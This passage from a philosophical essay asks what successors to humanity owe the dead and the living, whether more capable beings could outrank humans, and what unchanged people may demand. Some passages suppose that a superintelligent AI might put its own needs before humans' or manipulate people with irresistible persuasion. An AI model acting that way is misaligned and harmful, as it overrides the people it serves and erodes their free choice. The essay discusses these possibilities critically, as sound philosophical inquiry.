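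Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified in doing so. The neighbours have a reason to make the most of the money, but doing without the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own and may be too much to ask. Kaczmarek and Beard also reject any sharp line between sacrifices that were worthwhile and sacrifices that were not. How much we must do depends on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without our help, on what we would have to give up to help, and on whether we are the sort of people who would give it up anyway.

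This view of gifts is sensible, but it makes the duty to continue humanity easy to outweigh. The workers in Leningrad died more than eighty years ago, and their seeds have been useful ever since. If humanity dwindled away over the next thousand years, their sacrifice would still have been very worthwhile, though less so than it might have been.

The other objection is that the argument assumes it is good for people to come into existence with good lives. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that they assume this, but they don't accept that we have a duty to create such people for their own sake. They think we should do so for the sake of those who made sacrifices to give them a future. They also think the assumption is plausible because it explains gratitude. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Many people born since then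 would never have existed if there had been a nuclear war, so they can't say that they would otherwise have been worse off, but they are still right to be grateful to him.

### Could successors finish the business?

Kaczmarek and Beard argue against extinction, but their account doesn't address whether beings other than humans could make our ancestors' sacrifices worthwhile. Suppose Michael donates part of his liver to Jeff. Jeff later grows tired of life and, before he dies, arranges for surgeons to give it to a woman who lives happily for another thirty years. Michael wanted to save a life, and he has. If he had been Jeff's brother and had wanted to save Jeff, he might see it differently. Similarly, whether successors can take our place depends on what was supposed to make our ancestors' sacrifices worthwhile.

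Predecessors who have died could be owed the well-being of whoever lives later, later beings' enjoyment of the best things in life, such as love, knowledge and music, or later beings' continued care for the things that earlier people valued. The table shows how these three readings apply to four possible successor populations.

| Successors | Later well-being | Enjoyment of the best things | Continued care for what people valued |
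|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly happy, with no art, science or friendship | They complete the business, perhaps better than humans would | They do not | They do not |
| Excellent lives and a rich culture of their own, with ours forgotten | They complete it | They complete it | They do not |
| Modestly good lives, spent enjoying and looking after human music, farms and archives | They complete it only in part if humans would have lived better | They complete it | They complete it |
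| Unconscious machines that preserve every human record | They do not | They do not | They do only if caring requires no feelings |

On the first reading, the argument supports replacement instead of opposing it. Kaczmarek and Beard think that we should try to get as much value as possible from past sacrifices. If Shiller is right that artificial beings could live much better than we do, the dead would have a complaint against us for refusing to make way. The limit that protects our own idea of a good life would probably still mean that existing people have no duty to dwindle, but this would be for their own sake, not because the dead objected to successors.

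The second reading is more selective. It excludes contented beings who understand nothing, but includes any successors who can do what we hoped our descendants would do. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops a related idea from Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped before some of its long projects were complete. Knutzen emphasises making progress with such projects, mainly science, whereas Scheffler emphasises preserving what people already value. If progress is what matters, successors who finished physics in a century might complete that project sooner than we could, even if they took no interest in the rest of our culture.

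The third reading fits the workers in Leningrad best. They wanted people to keep the seeds alive and plant them. Successors who didn't eat would have no practical use for wheat, so they would need another reason to look after it, perhaps that they knew who had starved for it. Being human is not enough on this reading either. Frick imagines a world where each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next one is born. The species survives, but its traditions and its sense of history do not. Artificial successors who remembered us could do more for our predecessors than those humans would.

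No single interpretation seems to fit every sacrifice. A woman who died fighting slavery wanted nobody to be a slave. An empty planet would satisfy her wish, and so would almost any successors, unless they enslaved humans or each other. Knutzen similarly says that past injustices give us reasons to make amends but not to keep the species going. So the dead would probably disagree about a given successor population, and one that was happy but forgot them, for example, would satisfy only some of them.

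### Communities that outlive their members

The philosopher Janna Thompson defends duties arising from the past without assuming that the living can benefit the dead. In February 2008, Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, apologised for the policies under which earlier governments had taken Aboriginal children from their families. Most of the citizens he represented had played no part in those policies. In *Apology, historical obligations and the ethics of memory*, Thompson (2009) argues that citizens nevertheless ought to remember what their predecessors did, apologise for injustices and make recompense.

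She bases this on a kind of cooperation between generations. A country that signs a treaty or borrows money for fifty years expects later citizens to keep the agreement, so it can hardly refuse to honour the agreements it has inherited. Individuals rely on later people too. They want to leave something to their children, and want others not to lie about them when they can no longer answer. A society that allowed anyone to ignore wills and slander the dead would make it hard for the living to plan for anything beyond their deaths.

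Thompson suggests testing a demand on later people by asking whether we would accept it as fair from earlier ones. We may ask our children to remember what we gave up for them, but we may not insist that they keep our religion or carry on our projects, since we wouldn't accept such orders from our great-grandparents. This test gives the dead less than Kaczmarek and Beard do. It also gives them less than the British political philosopher David Miller, quoted in *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (2020), who says that people born into a nation inherit an obligation to continue their forebears' work. By Thompson's test, our predecessors could probably ask successors to remember them, but not ask us to prevent successors from existing.

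Successors could inherit the community's obligations in this way only if they belonged to it. In *Birthright Entitlements and Obligations in an Intergenerational Political Society* (2023), Thompson examines the principle that people acquire membership, with its rights and duties, by birth or adoption. An artificial daughter adopted by a human couple could presumably become a citizen. If humanity dwindled and such daughters gradually became the majority, the country would keep its treaties and debts, and its new citizens would be responsible for them as immigrants' children are now. Successors who killed everyone and took the land would not have joined the community. They would owe compensation as wrongdoers rather than as heirs, but nobody would be left to receive it.

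Successors' obligations to the dead might also rest on something other than membership. In *A troubled inheritance*, Garner (2024) proposes that present groups come to answer for past injustice because they inherit agency through social learning. Garner also considers explanations based on enduring structures, institutions that remain liable, and national communities, and finds them all inadequate. If this is right, successors who had learned from humans how to live together might inherit some of our obligations even after they had abolished every human institution. In *Posthumous dignity of dead persons*, De Baets (2023) holds that the living, the dead and the unborn form one moral community because each generation passes its heritage on to the next. He is writing about humans, but successors who received the same heritage would seem to belong to that community too.

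### Promises, debts, wills, graves and archives

The grounds for obligations to the dead apply differently to different parts of the inheritance. A promise usually binds the person who made it. A man who promised his mother that he would look after her grave is still bound after uploading himself, provided he survives the procedure. Many promises to the dead would therefore still have someone to keep them after conversion, but not after violent replacement.

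Institutions can keep a promise for much longer than a person can. In 2015, Yale University collected interest on a bond that a Dutch water board had issued in 1648 to pay for river defences. That board no longer exists, but the one that took over its work still pays about €11 a year. Successors who took over a government or a bank, along with everything it owned, would have the same reason to pay its debts, because it would be unfair to keep a reservoir, for example, and cancel the bonds that paid for it.

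Wills depend more on custom. According to *Rights of the Dead*, an article on American law, most contracts survive a person's death unless they are personal in nature, but courts sometimes ignore a will's instructions about property. Some states also allow no claim for defaming the dead. Many of these rules help control or encourage the living, but the article argues that people also want to honour the wishes of the dead, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Successors might not share this desire. If a will left a house to a human niece, she could complain if successors took it, but once the last human had died, no human would be left to defend a will's request to keep a garden as it is.

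Graves and archives would be most at risk, because they matter most to people who know the names in them. On Thompson's view, successors who belonged to our community would owe us remembrance, which would be difficult if they had erased the archives. But they wouldn't have to admire us. An accurate archive would also record slavery and concentration camps, and successors who had inherited our obligations might owe apologies for them.

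### The rule of the dead

Thomas Jefferson thought the dead should have no power over the living. He wrote that one generation is to another "as one independent nation to another". In 1789 he used mortality tables to calculate that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and proposed that laws and public debts expire after that period. If everyone who ever lived had a vote today, the dead would outnumber the living by more than ten to one and could decide every question, including whether there should be successors.

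Jefferson's rule would protect successors from us, but it would cause trouble for existing people much sooner. Nobody would lend a government money for thirty years if its debts lapsed after nineteen, and a woman who made a promise to her community's future at sixty could expect it to lapse before she died. Thompson's test allows for most of what was right in Jefferson's complaint, because it lets later people refuse demands that we would refuse ourselves.

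Property law has a different compromise. Under a traditional English rule, a gift fails if it might remain uncertain for more than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when it took effect. This lets people provide for their grandchildren but not control their land forever. The rule depends on everybody dying. If uploaded people counted as alive and never died, the 21 years might never begin, and successors would need a fixed limit instead.

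Jeremy Waldron argues that even claims based on injustice can fade as circumstances change, because other people build their lives around the land or goods. Claims based on gifts and memorials can fade for the same reason. Graves for a hundred billion people, at 2.5 square metres each, would cover slightly more land than the United Kingdom, and we don't preserve all graves ourselves. Successors who needed the space could reasonably move a cemetery after a few centuries, but they would have a much weaker excuse for forgetting who was buried there. The names and dates of a hundred billion people, at a hundred characters each, would fit on a single modern hard drive, although nobody wrote most of them down.

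## Would more capable successors owe humans less than humans owe each other?

Most people think that a human life matters more than a mouse's, usually because humans can do things that mice can't, such as make plans, judge right and wrong, and answer to each other. Successors might surpass us in these abilities by as much as we surpass mice. If such a gap entitles us to test medicines on mice, it might also entitle successors to test medicines on us.

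A right not to be killed seemed the most reliable protection for existing people against anyone who would replace them to raise total happiness, but it protects them only if it binds the killer. Moral status determines how strongly a being's interests and rights bind others. If status rises with ability, a more capable successor might be entitled to set aside a right that no human may violate.

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. One is a human woman and the other is a successor, a biologically enhanced being who reasons far better than she does. Either would live another forty years with the drug. If they have equal status, the doctors should probably toss a coin. If the successor has higher status, perhaps it should get the dose. In a second case, there is no dose, but the doctors could make one for the successor from the woman's liver, which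 would kill her. Higher status might give the successor priority for the drug in the first case without justifying killing the woman in the second.

### Agar's argument for a higher status

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012) argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that beings with a higher moral status than ours could probably exist. He calls them "post-persons" and people like us "mere persons".

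Agar starts from three levels of moral status that many philosophers already accept. Rocks have none, sheep and toads have some because they can feel, and persons have more because they can reason about what to do. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit, whereas knowledge of English is complete once someone knows the whole language. Since we find three levels within the small range of minds we have met, Agar thinks the endless range above us probably contains more. He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from one example, while his argument extrapolates from three.

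Nobody can say what the fourth level would consist of, but Agar argues that if higher levels exist, we should expect to be unable to describe them. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof, even if slowly and with mistakes. Likewise, anyone who really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could do some of it, and would therefore be a post-person too.

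He proposes that we defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do. For example, it still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians say so. He expects that much cleverer beings would probably conclude that they had a higher status than we do.

The comparison with mathematicians is weak in one respect, because a mathematician gains nothing if 0.999 recurring equals 1, while successors who concluded that they outranked us would gain priority over us. Many slaveholders sincerely believed in their own superiority. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, notes that successors might instead consider us their equals, just as some philosophers consider great apes our equals, though he adds that nobody can know this in advance.

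The three levels also provide less evidence for a higher status than Agar suggests. Each step between them involves a new kind of ability, first feeling and then reasoning, but a post-person might only have much more of an ability we already have. Agar puts sheep and toads on the same level, although a sheep's mind presumably far exceeds a toad's. So his argument makes a higher status hard to rule out but does little to show that one is likely.

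### Emergencies and opportunities

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the inviolability philosophers often attribute to persons comes in degrees, so other beings could have even stronger protection. Most of us would allow someone to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant if this were the only way to save a nearby town, so our own protection is very strong but not absolute. Even if it is permissible to kill one innocent human to save ten thousand others, it might be wrong to kill a post-person to save ten thousand humans.

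Agar calls such cases "supreme emergencies". If post-persons could sacrifice humans only in emergencies, humans might not lose much, because emergencies are rare. He is much more worried about "supreme opportunities", in which a sacrifice would produce a great benefit rather than prevent a disaster. We don't allow researchers to kill a human in an experiment, however much they might learn, but they kill monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. The table shows how both kinds of sacrifice would work on Agar's account, which assumes that our present treatment of animals is broadly permissible.

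| Who is sacrificed, and for whom | To prevent a disaster | To gain a great benefit |
|---|---|---|
| An animal, for humans | Permissible | Permissible, as in medical research |
| A human, for other humans | Permissible only to save a great many lives | Wrong |
| A human, for post-persons | Permissible, perhaps to save far fewer lives | Permissible if the benefit is large enough |
| A post-person, for humans | Wrong unless it saves even more lives, if ever permissible | Wrong |

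On this account, the successor would get the dose instead of the woman in the hospital, and if there were no dose, the doctors might be entitled to take her liver. Agar points out that humans would make especially good subjects for research into successors' diseases if the successors had developed from humans. He also mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter, possibly including human bodies, into material for thinking.

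Agar's argument depends on why we may not sacrifice one human to benefit others. One possible reason is that humans can reason about what to do, which would remain true however many post-persons there were. Another is that nothing has a higher status than humans, which would stop being true as soon as the first post-person existed. Agar prefers the second explanation because beings of higher status generally seem entitled to sacrifice lower ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on rhesus monkeys.

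But these examples fit the first explanation equally well. Carrots and monkeys can't reason about what to do as humans can, so we would expect to be allowed to sacrifice them under either explanation. Only a case in which a being that can reason is outranked by another being could distinguish the two explanations, and we have never met one. Someone who thinks painful experiments on monkeys are wrong will find the pattern even less convincing.

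Agar concludes that we should not create post-persons, or even enhance people's minds so much that we might create them by accident. He assumes for the sake of argument that post-persons would always treat humans as humans deserve. The woman could then have no complaint against the doctors who took her liver, but she could complain about the people who created post-persons knowing what post-persons would be entitled to do. Agar compares her with people who starve after climate change has made food scarce. Even if everyone shares the remaining food fairly, those who starve can complain about the people who caused the scarcity.

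He describes post-persons as "especially morally needy beings". He argues that their needs would come before ours once they existed, but that we have no duty to create them, and if we don't, those needs never arise. If he is right, the people who would make successors owe it to existing people not to create anyone whose needs could come before theirs. This duty would hold even if the successors were certain to behave perfectly.

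### Buchanan's threshold

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that anything could have a higher moral status than a person. He was the first to examine the idea systematically, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). Drawing on Kant, he describes a person as a being that can respond to reasons and take part in practices of accountability, by justifying its actions to others and asking them to justify theirs. Buchanan treats this ability as a threshold, so every being that reaches it has the same status, and reasoning better doesn't raise that status.

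This fits how we treat each other. A brilliant judge has no better claim to a kidney transplant than someone who is easily confused. If the successor only reasons better than the woman in the hospital, the doctors should toss a coin to decide who gets the dose, and they may not touch her liver.

The threshold also seems less arbitrary given what accountability involves. A successor who wanted the dose could tell the woman why it should get the dose, and she could dispute its reasons, whereas nobody can justify anything to a mouse. But if no human could follow the successor's reasons, the woman would be closer to the mouse's position. The threshold protects her most clearly if successors can explain their case in terms she understands, even if they have to simplify it.

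Buchanan accepts that our failure to imagine a higher threshold doesn't prove there isn't one, but he thinks people who believe in one should say what it would be like. Agar's point about Gödel's theorem explains why they might not be able to, but the same explanation could be given for failing to describe thresholds that don't exist.

One weakness of the threshold is that it excludes humans who can't respond to reasons, such as six-month-old babies and some people with severe dementia. Anyone who relies on it to protect humans from successors needs a separate account of why successors may not experiment on these people.

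### Where the line falls

The philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that equality among humans is compatible with the possibility of beings with higher moral status. He distinguishes a strong threshold, beyond which no improvement could raise a being's status, from a weak one, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but much larger ones might. Human reasoning varies only moderately compared with what might be possible, so either threshold would give all human persons equal status. Douglas also warns that our dislike of being outranked is not evidence about how moral status is structured.

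Agar explains weak thresholds with the example of a Spanish language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Some intermediate students speak much better than others, but they all receive the same lessons. A big enough improvement still moves a student into the next class.

But the best intermediate student may be only slightly worse than the weakest advanced student, and this becomes a problem if enhancement is gradual. Brennan recommends reaching radical enhancement through many moderate enhancements, with each generation improving a little on the last. If there is a weak threshold, one generation will cross it. A daughter could then outrank her mother even though she improved on her mother no more than her mother improved on her grandmother. That small difference in ability would entitle the daughter to the drug if both needed it, and might also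 entitle her to her mother's liver.

A school can draw the line wherever it suits the timetable, because little depends on it. It is much harder to believe that a slight difference in reasoning determines whether doctors may kill someone. A believer in weak thresholds could say that status rises gradually across a region instead of jumping at a point. The daughter would then outrank her mother only slightly. But humans within that region would be unequal too, so to keep all humans equal, the region would have to begin above the whole human range.

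This problem also affects the line between animals and persons. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends the view that all such thresholds are arbitrary but that we can't do without them. It argues that we can't coherently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons have a much higher status than animals. If this is right, the safest way to deny that successors outrank us may be to deny that we outrank mice. Many people who want to be equal to successors would be reluctant to do that.

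### Could the loss be made up?

Douglas is sympathetic to Agar's claim that a higher status is possible, but he doesn't think this makes it wrong to create post-persons. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he calls the harm that worries Agar a "meta-harm", because it consists in becoming someone others are permitted to harm. He then asks whether humans would be worse off overall.

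Agar expects post-persons to help humans only after meeting all their own needs, just as the benefits of animal research rarely go to the animals. A rhesus monkey may help scientists find a treatment for Parkinson's disease, but we would object if a doctor put a monkey with Parkinson's ahead of a human on the waiting list. Similarly, a human patient might lose a dose of medicine even to a successor with a much milder illness.

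Douglas objects to this inference because Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans only in morally justified ways, whereas humans often mistreat monkeys. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated monkeys only as they should. If morality requires us to compensate animals generously for what we do to them, monkeys in that world might not be worse off because we exist.

Suppose that without successors a human has a 1% chance of dying each year. Successors' medicine reduces this to 0.3%, but they sacrifice another 0.1% of humans each year for research. The total yearly risk is then 0.4%, so each human can expect to live longer than they would without successors. The woman who comes second in the queue may also have a weaker complaint if successors invented the drug, because without them the dose would not exist.

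In a population of eight billion, though, 0.1% is eight million people killed every year. On average, the arrangement would have improved their prospects beforehand, but nobody could compensate them once they were dead. A lower risk of death is a good reason to accept an arrangement for oneself, but a much weaker reason to impose it on people who would rather keep their immunity and accept the risks of relying on human medicine.

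Douglas also argues that even an uncompensated harm could be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to create persons in a world that has all of today's animals but no persons. Persons would make the animals' lives worse, but many of these persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. Likewise, the rich lives of post-persons might justify what humans would lose.

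We may not be the best judges of this example, since the persons in it are beings like us. The observer also has nothing to lose and owes the animals no explanation, while people who created post-persons would be making other humans easier to sacrifice, and doing so without their agreement. On this argument, the happiness of beings who don't yet exist can justify harming people who do, so anyone who rejected that trade-off in Shiller's case for replacement will probably reject it here.

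The case for creating post-persons is stronger if existing people become them. Converts who survived the change would be better protected than before, and on Douglas's account this benefit counts in favour of the change. In earlier work, he suggested that defenders of enhancement could admit that unenhanced people might lose some of their immunity to permissible harm but deny that the overall distribution of immunity would get worse. If 600 people in a town of 1,000 converted, for example, 600 would become harder to sacrifice and 400 easier. The town as a whole may be no worse off, but the 400 would get nothing in return for the protection they lost.

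### Which abilities matter?

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller doubts that greater abilities would bring a higher moral status. He thinks talk about moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in ability that strike us as morally relevant. For example, we say rocks have no status because a rock can't feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt or kill it. He adds that creating enhanced people would not be wrong even if they did have a higher status.

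If status is shorthand, we have to ask which of the successor's abilities are relevant to the decision at hand. The successor in the hospital can solve equations that the woman can't read, which might be a good reason to put it in charge of designing bridges. But the drug keeps people alive, and she can lose her life and dread losing it just as the successor can, so its talent for mathematics gives it no better claim to the dose. Comparing them this way seems more sensible than asking which has the higher rank overall.

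Equal moral status does not guarantee equal treatment. Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Suppose a single dose of a drug would give either a successor another four hundred years of life or a woman another forty. A follower of Singer might give the dose to the successor because it has more to lose, while still holding that the two have equal status.

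### If successors were better than us

In his earlier book, *Humanity's End*, Agar argued that humans may prevent the existence of morally enhanced people because such people could harm the interests of everyone else. Ingmar Persson replies in *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* that this overlooks the difference between permissible and impermissible harm. He argues that only impermissible harm would give humans a reason to prevent such people from existing, and that morally enhanced people would be unlikely to cause it.

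By Persson's argument, if the doctors would be right to give the dose to the successor, the woman's loss is no reason to have prevented successors from existing. If giving it to the successor would be wrong, morally better successors would probably refuse it. The argument doesn't settle who should get the dose.

The second half of this is reassuring, but the first half seems too strong. A couple with two children may decide against a third because the two they have would get less of their time and money. A third child would do nothing wrong by needing its share, and the parents would be right to provide it, but the effect on the other two is still a good reason not to have another child. Existing people could likewise have a good reason not to create beings with first claim on every hospital bed, even if those beings would never take more than they were entitled to.

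### What successors owe and what they would do

We can't predict from these arguments how successors would behave. They might owe us as much as humans owe each other and still let us starve, as humans have often done to their equals. They might also treat us very well despite owing us less, just as many people spend thousands of pounds on surgery for a dog they don't consider their equal. A successor in the hospital might let the woman have the dose out of kindness.

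Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists principles that a superintelligent artificial mind might adopt towards humans. One is that it may treat weaker beings well because it hopes for the same from its own, still more powerful successors. Another is that it would put its own needs before ours. Van Belle has high confidence in both, but low confidence that more conscious beings would be morally better. These ratings are subjective, and he says there is no empirical evidence for the principles.

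Successors who hoped to be spared by their own superiors would have a selfish reason to reject Agar's hierarchy. A being that sacrificed humans because it reasoned better would have no grounds to object if something that reasoned even better sacrificed it. But this reason would be weak for successors who expected never to be surpassed, or who could prevent anyone from building their superiors.

Persson's reassurance is also conditional, since it covers only successors who are morally enhanced. Their makers might fail at moral enhancement, or care only about making them intelligent. A highly intelligent successor with ordinary human selfishness might sincerely accept Buchanan's threshold and still take the dose. Whether anyone could stop it would depend on power rather than moral status.

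## What can people who wish to remain unchanged demand?

People who remain unchanged might live among successors who outnumber them, outlive them and outbid them for almost everything. They could make six demands. The weakest would burden other people very little, and the strongest would let a small minority control everyone's future.

### From a right to refuse to a veto

The weakest demand is that nobody alter them by force. It rests on the right over one's own body, which also forbids surgeons to operate on patients who refuse. This demand can still conflict with other people's safety. In 1905, the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on Henning Jacobson, a Massachusetts pastor who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an epidemic. The state did not vaccinate him by force. Likewise, if unchanged humans carried a disease that was deadly to converts, successors could impose a quarantine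 without altering anyone's body.

Force has to include more than physical coercion. If a woman converts after hearing an argument designed so that no human could resist it, she has hardly made a free choice. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that powerful AI systems might easily persuade humans, and that neurological technology could control people's motives directly. They suggest limiting people's exposure to such persuasion, or giving them guardian AIs to screen it.

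People who remain unchanged could also demand to keep what they own. A farmer can already refuse to sell her land to a neighbour who would use it better, though she must pay taxes and may face compulsory purchase. But this demand would not help people who own nothing, and according to the World Inequality Report 2022, the poorest half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth. It also covers only what people own now, whereas most of the resources within reach of an advanced civilisation are in space and belong to nobody.

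A guaranteed share of resources would help people who own nothing. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that landowners owe everyone compensation for taking what had been a common inheritance. He proposed paying each person £15 at twenty-one and £10 a year from fifty. Existing people could make the same argument if successors took sunlight and asteroids. But Paine gave every person an equal claim to the Earth, so successors with the moral status of persons could ask for equal payments.

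Money alone would not maintain a human way of life, so people might also demand land and institutions of their own. A pension doesn't guarantee that there will be hospitals that treat human bodies, or courts where the judge thinks at the defendant's pace. Successors would have to stay off some land they could otherwise use. People who remain unchanged might also have nothing in common except their refusal to change. A Catholic farmer in Poland and an atheist pianist in Seoul would probably not want to share a town, so the unchanged population might need many small territories instead of one.

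People who wish to remain unchanged can also demand the right to raise human children. Without it, all their other demands would lapse when the present generation died. But each child would need a share too, and her interests might conflict with her parents' wishes.

The strongest demand is a veto over the whole change. A man might demand this because he wants to live in a world where being human is normal, which no reserve can give him. But the right that protects him from forced conversion also protects his neighbours if they choose to convert, and he can't rely on it for himself while denying it to them. A veto over creating entirely new beings would avoid this inconsistency, since it wouldn't restrict what people do with their own bodies.

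### How refusing becomes expensive

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, generally accept the first demand. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who fears that infants, disabled people or unenhanced people would lose some of their moral status if enhanced people arrived. Bostrom answers that some people can gain moral status without others losing it, as happened when Western societies extended full status to women, non-white people and men without property. He thinks a liberal democracy should normally restrict people's choices about their own bodies and reproduction only when those choices harm someone else.

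History gives people who wish to remain unchanged more reassurance about their moral status than about their power and resources. Giving women the vote did not lower men's moral status, but it roughly halved the weight of each man's vote.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil described a 2099 in which special legislation protects "mostly original substrate humans", people who still think with unenhanced biological brains. But he also expected that people without neural implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversation with people who had them, so they would have legal rights but be unable to follow their society's debates.

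Staying unchanged could become expensive even if nobody intended it. Suppose a hospital for ordinary human bodies costs £100 million a year to run, however few people use it. If it serves 500,000 people, each pays £200. If 90% of them convert, the rest pay £2,000 each, and if 99% convert, the rest pay £20,000. Each conversion raises the price for those who remain, which may lead some of them to convert too. The last few might convert even though they would happily have stayed unchanged if the others had.

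Deaf communities already face a mild version of this pressure. In several rich countries, most children born deaf now receive cochlear implants. As fewer children learn to sign, schools for the deaf lose pupils, and a deaf woman who never wanted an implant has fewer people to sign with. It is hard to argue that parents who chose an implant for their own child have wronged that woman.

Nozick gives a reason to think that nobody is wronged in such cases. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree about who is most attractive. Once 25 couples have married, the remaining man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thinks their choice is still voluntary, because everyone else was only exercising their rights.

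This argument is persuasive about marriage, because nobody owes anyone a spouse. But people owe each other some things, such as emergency treatment, and those obligations may remain after some of them convert. So whether pressure to convert wrongs anyone depends on where it comes from. A man's friends do not wrong him if he feels lonely because they have uploaded themselves, but a government that closes the last human hospital to make people convert is threatening them with the loss of medical care.

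The Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers unless this would cause undue hardship. An airline doesn't have to employ a blind pilot, but an accountancy firm can't reject someone in a wheelchair just to avoid building a ramp. By the same standard, successors might have to publish laws in a form that humans could understand, keep some public offices open to them, and go on making human medicines, but they wouldn't have to slow down every meeting to human speed. The richer successors became, the harder it would be for them to claim undue hardship.

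Bostrom and Shulman point out that employers, religious authorities, friends and family may press people to accept changes to their minds, and that a change can remove the wish to reverse it. If a woman joins the successor population to keep her job, and the procedure itself makes her glad she did, her later happiness is little evidence that the pressure was fair. They suggest that a digital mind could keep a saved copy of itself from before a change, and that the copy could examine the effects and approve or veto the change. That might protect someone who had already been uploaded, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to upload.

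### Minorities that already live apart

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of rights that a minority might claim. He defends some "external protections", which shield a group from the larger society's decisions, but rejects "internal restrictions", which limit the basic freedoms of the group's own members. On this view, an indigenous community may prevent outsiders from buying up its land, but may not punish a member for changing her religion. People who remain unchanged could therefore keep successors from taking over their districts, but could not forbid their own members to become successors.

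Kymlicka also thinks that claims to self-government are strongest for peoples, such as indigenous peoples, who already had their own territory and institutions when a larger state absorbed them. Immigrants have a weaker claim because most of them chose to leave their own societies. People who remain unchanged would be more like the absorbed peoples, because they would have stayed where they were while a new society grew up around them.

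Some rules that protect a group also restrict its members. Kymlicka notes that members of an indigenous community who can't sell their land can't easily borrow against it either. Suppose successors offer a human farmer a thousand times what her field is worth to any other human. If she and her neighbours may all accept such offers, the district could disappear through a series of voluntary sales, but a ban would make her give up a fortune for a community she might want to leave. A community could reasonably control sales to outsiders, but it would then owe her some help if she left.

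Rules about children raise the same conflict more sharply. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school after the eighth grade. State law required attendance until sixteen, and a local court had fined three fathers for keeping their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, at home. The Supreme Court accepted that high school would endanger the Amish way of life, and thought another year or two there would add little to the practical training the children received at home. Justice William O. Douglas partly dissented because only one of the three children had testified that she agreed with her father.

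In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that adults must keep in trust for them. A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, for example, but her parents can wrong her by making sure she will never be able to.

An Amish man who leaves his community at twenty can still study for the exams he missed. Whether a human child could catch up in the same way depends on the age at which enhancement is possible. If adults can convert, parents who leave their daughter unchanged keep her future open, perhaps more open than parents who convert her, since conversion might be irreversible.

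The question is harder if an improvement has to begin in the embryo, as Sparrow expects of large genetic enhancements. Whatever parents then choose, they close off one kind of life for their daughter. Her right to an open future can't settle which life that should be, so we have to ask how good her life would be if they left her unchanged. With human friends, human schools and work she could do well, it might be as good as most lives today. If she would be the only child in the city who couldn't follow the lessons, her parents would need a much better reason to leave her unchanged. So the right to have human children is most secure where people who remain unchanged have institutions of their own.

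Bostrom gives parents wide discretion over genetic enhancement and would let society overrule them only in exceptional cases, such as abuse or neglect. But *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* also claims that, if safe alternatives were available, it would be irresponsible to risk starting a child's life with diminished basic capacities or greater susceptibility to disease. He doesn't say that ordinary human abilities would count as diminished. If they did, because every other child had better ones, the freedom to refuse enhancement would last only one generation, since adults could remain unchanged but could not responsibly have children like themselves.

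A fairer standard would require parents to give a child what she needs for a good human life, but not everything she could have. Courts already order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses, and they could also order a cure for a fatal childhood disease. They would have no comparable reason to order a treatment that doubled a child's memory. A treatment that stopped ageing would fall between these cases, because refusing it might deprive her of centuries of life. But if it still worked at twenty, her parents could leave the decision to her.

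She would also need to be able to leave the community. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), several men asked for part of the assets of a Hutterite colony in Manitoba where they had worked for years. The colony had expelled them after they joined another church. The Supreme Court of Canada refused their request, because Hutterites hold all their property in common. The men were free to follow their new religion, but they had to start again with nothing.

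A right to leave a human community is worth little if people can't use it. A young woman who grew up there would need to know what life among successors was like, and enough education to understand what she was choosing. She would also need money to start with and some assurance that successors would accept her. If everyone had a guaranteed share of resources, her share should go with her. Losing it would make the community's hospital more expensive for everyone who stayed, but they have no right to keep her there to pay for it.

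The community could reasonably ask her to wait, though, perhaps by living among successors for a year before deciding, because she may be unable to reverse the conversion. This would restrict her, but only for long enough to help her decide more carefully.

### When successors benefit more

A guaranteed share would be hard to defend if successors were super-beneficiaries, who would gain far more well-being from it than existing people would. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. For example, they might cost much less to keep alive. They might also think thousands of times faster than we do, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

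Their pleasures might also be stronger. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers could make a mind whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. If well-being consists of satisfied preferences instead, they could make a mind that wanted only trivial things, such as for there to be at least fourteen stars.

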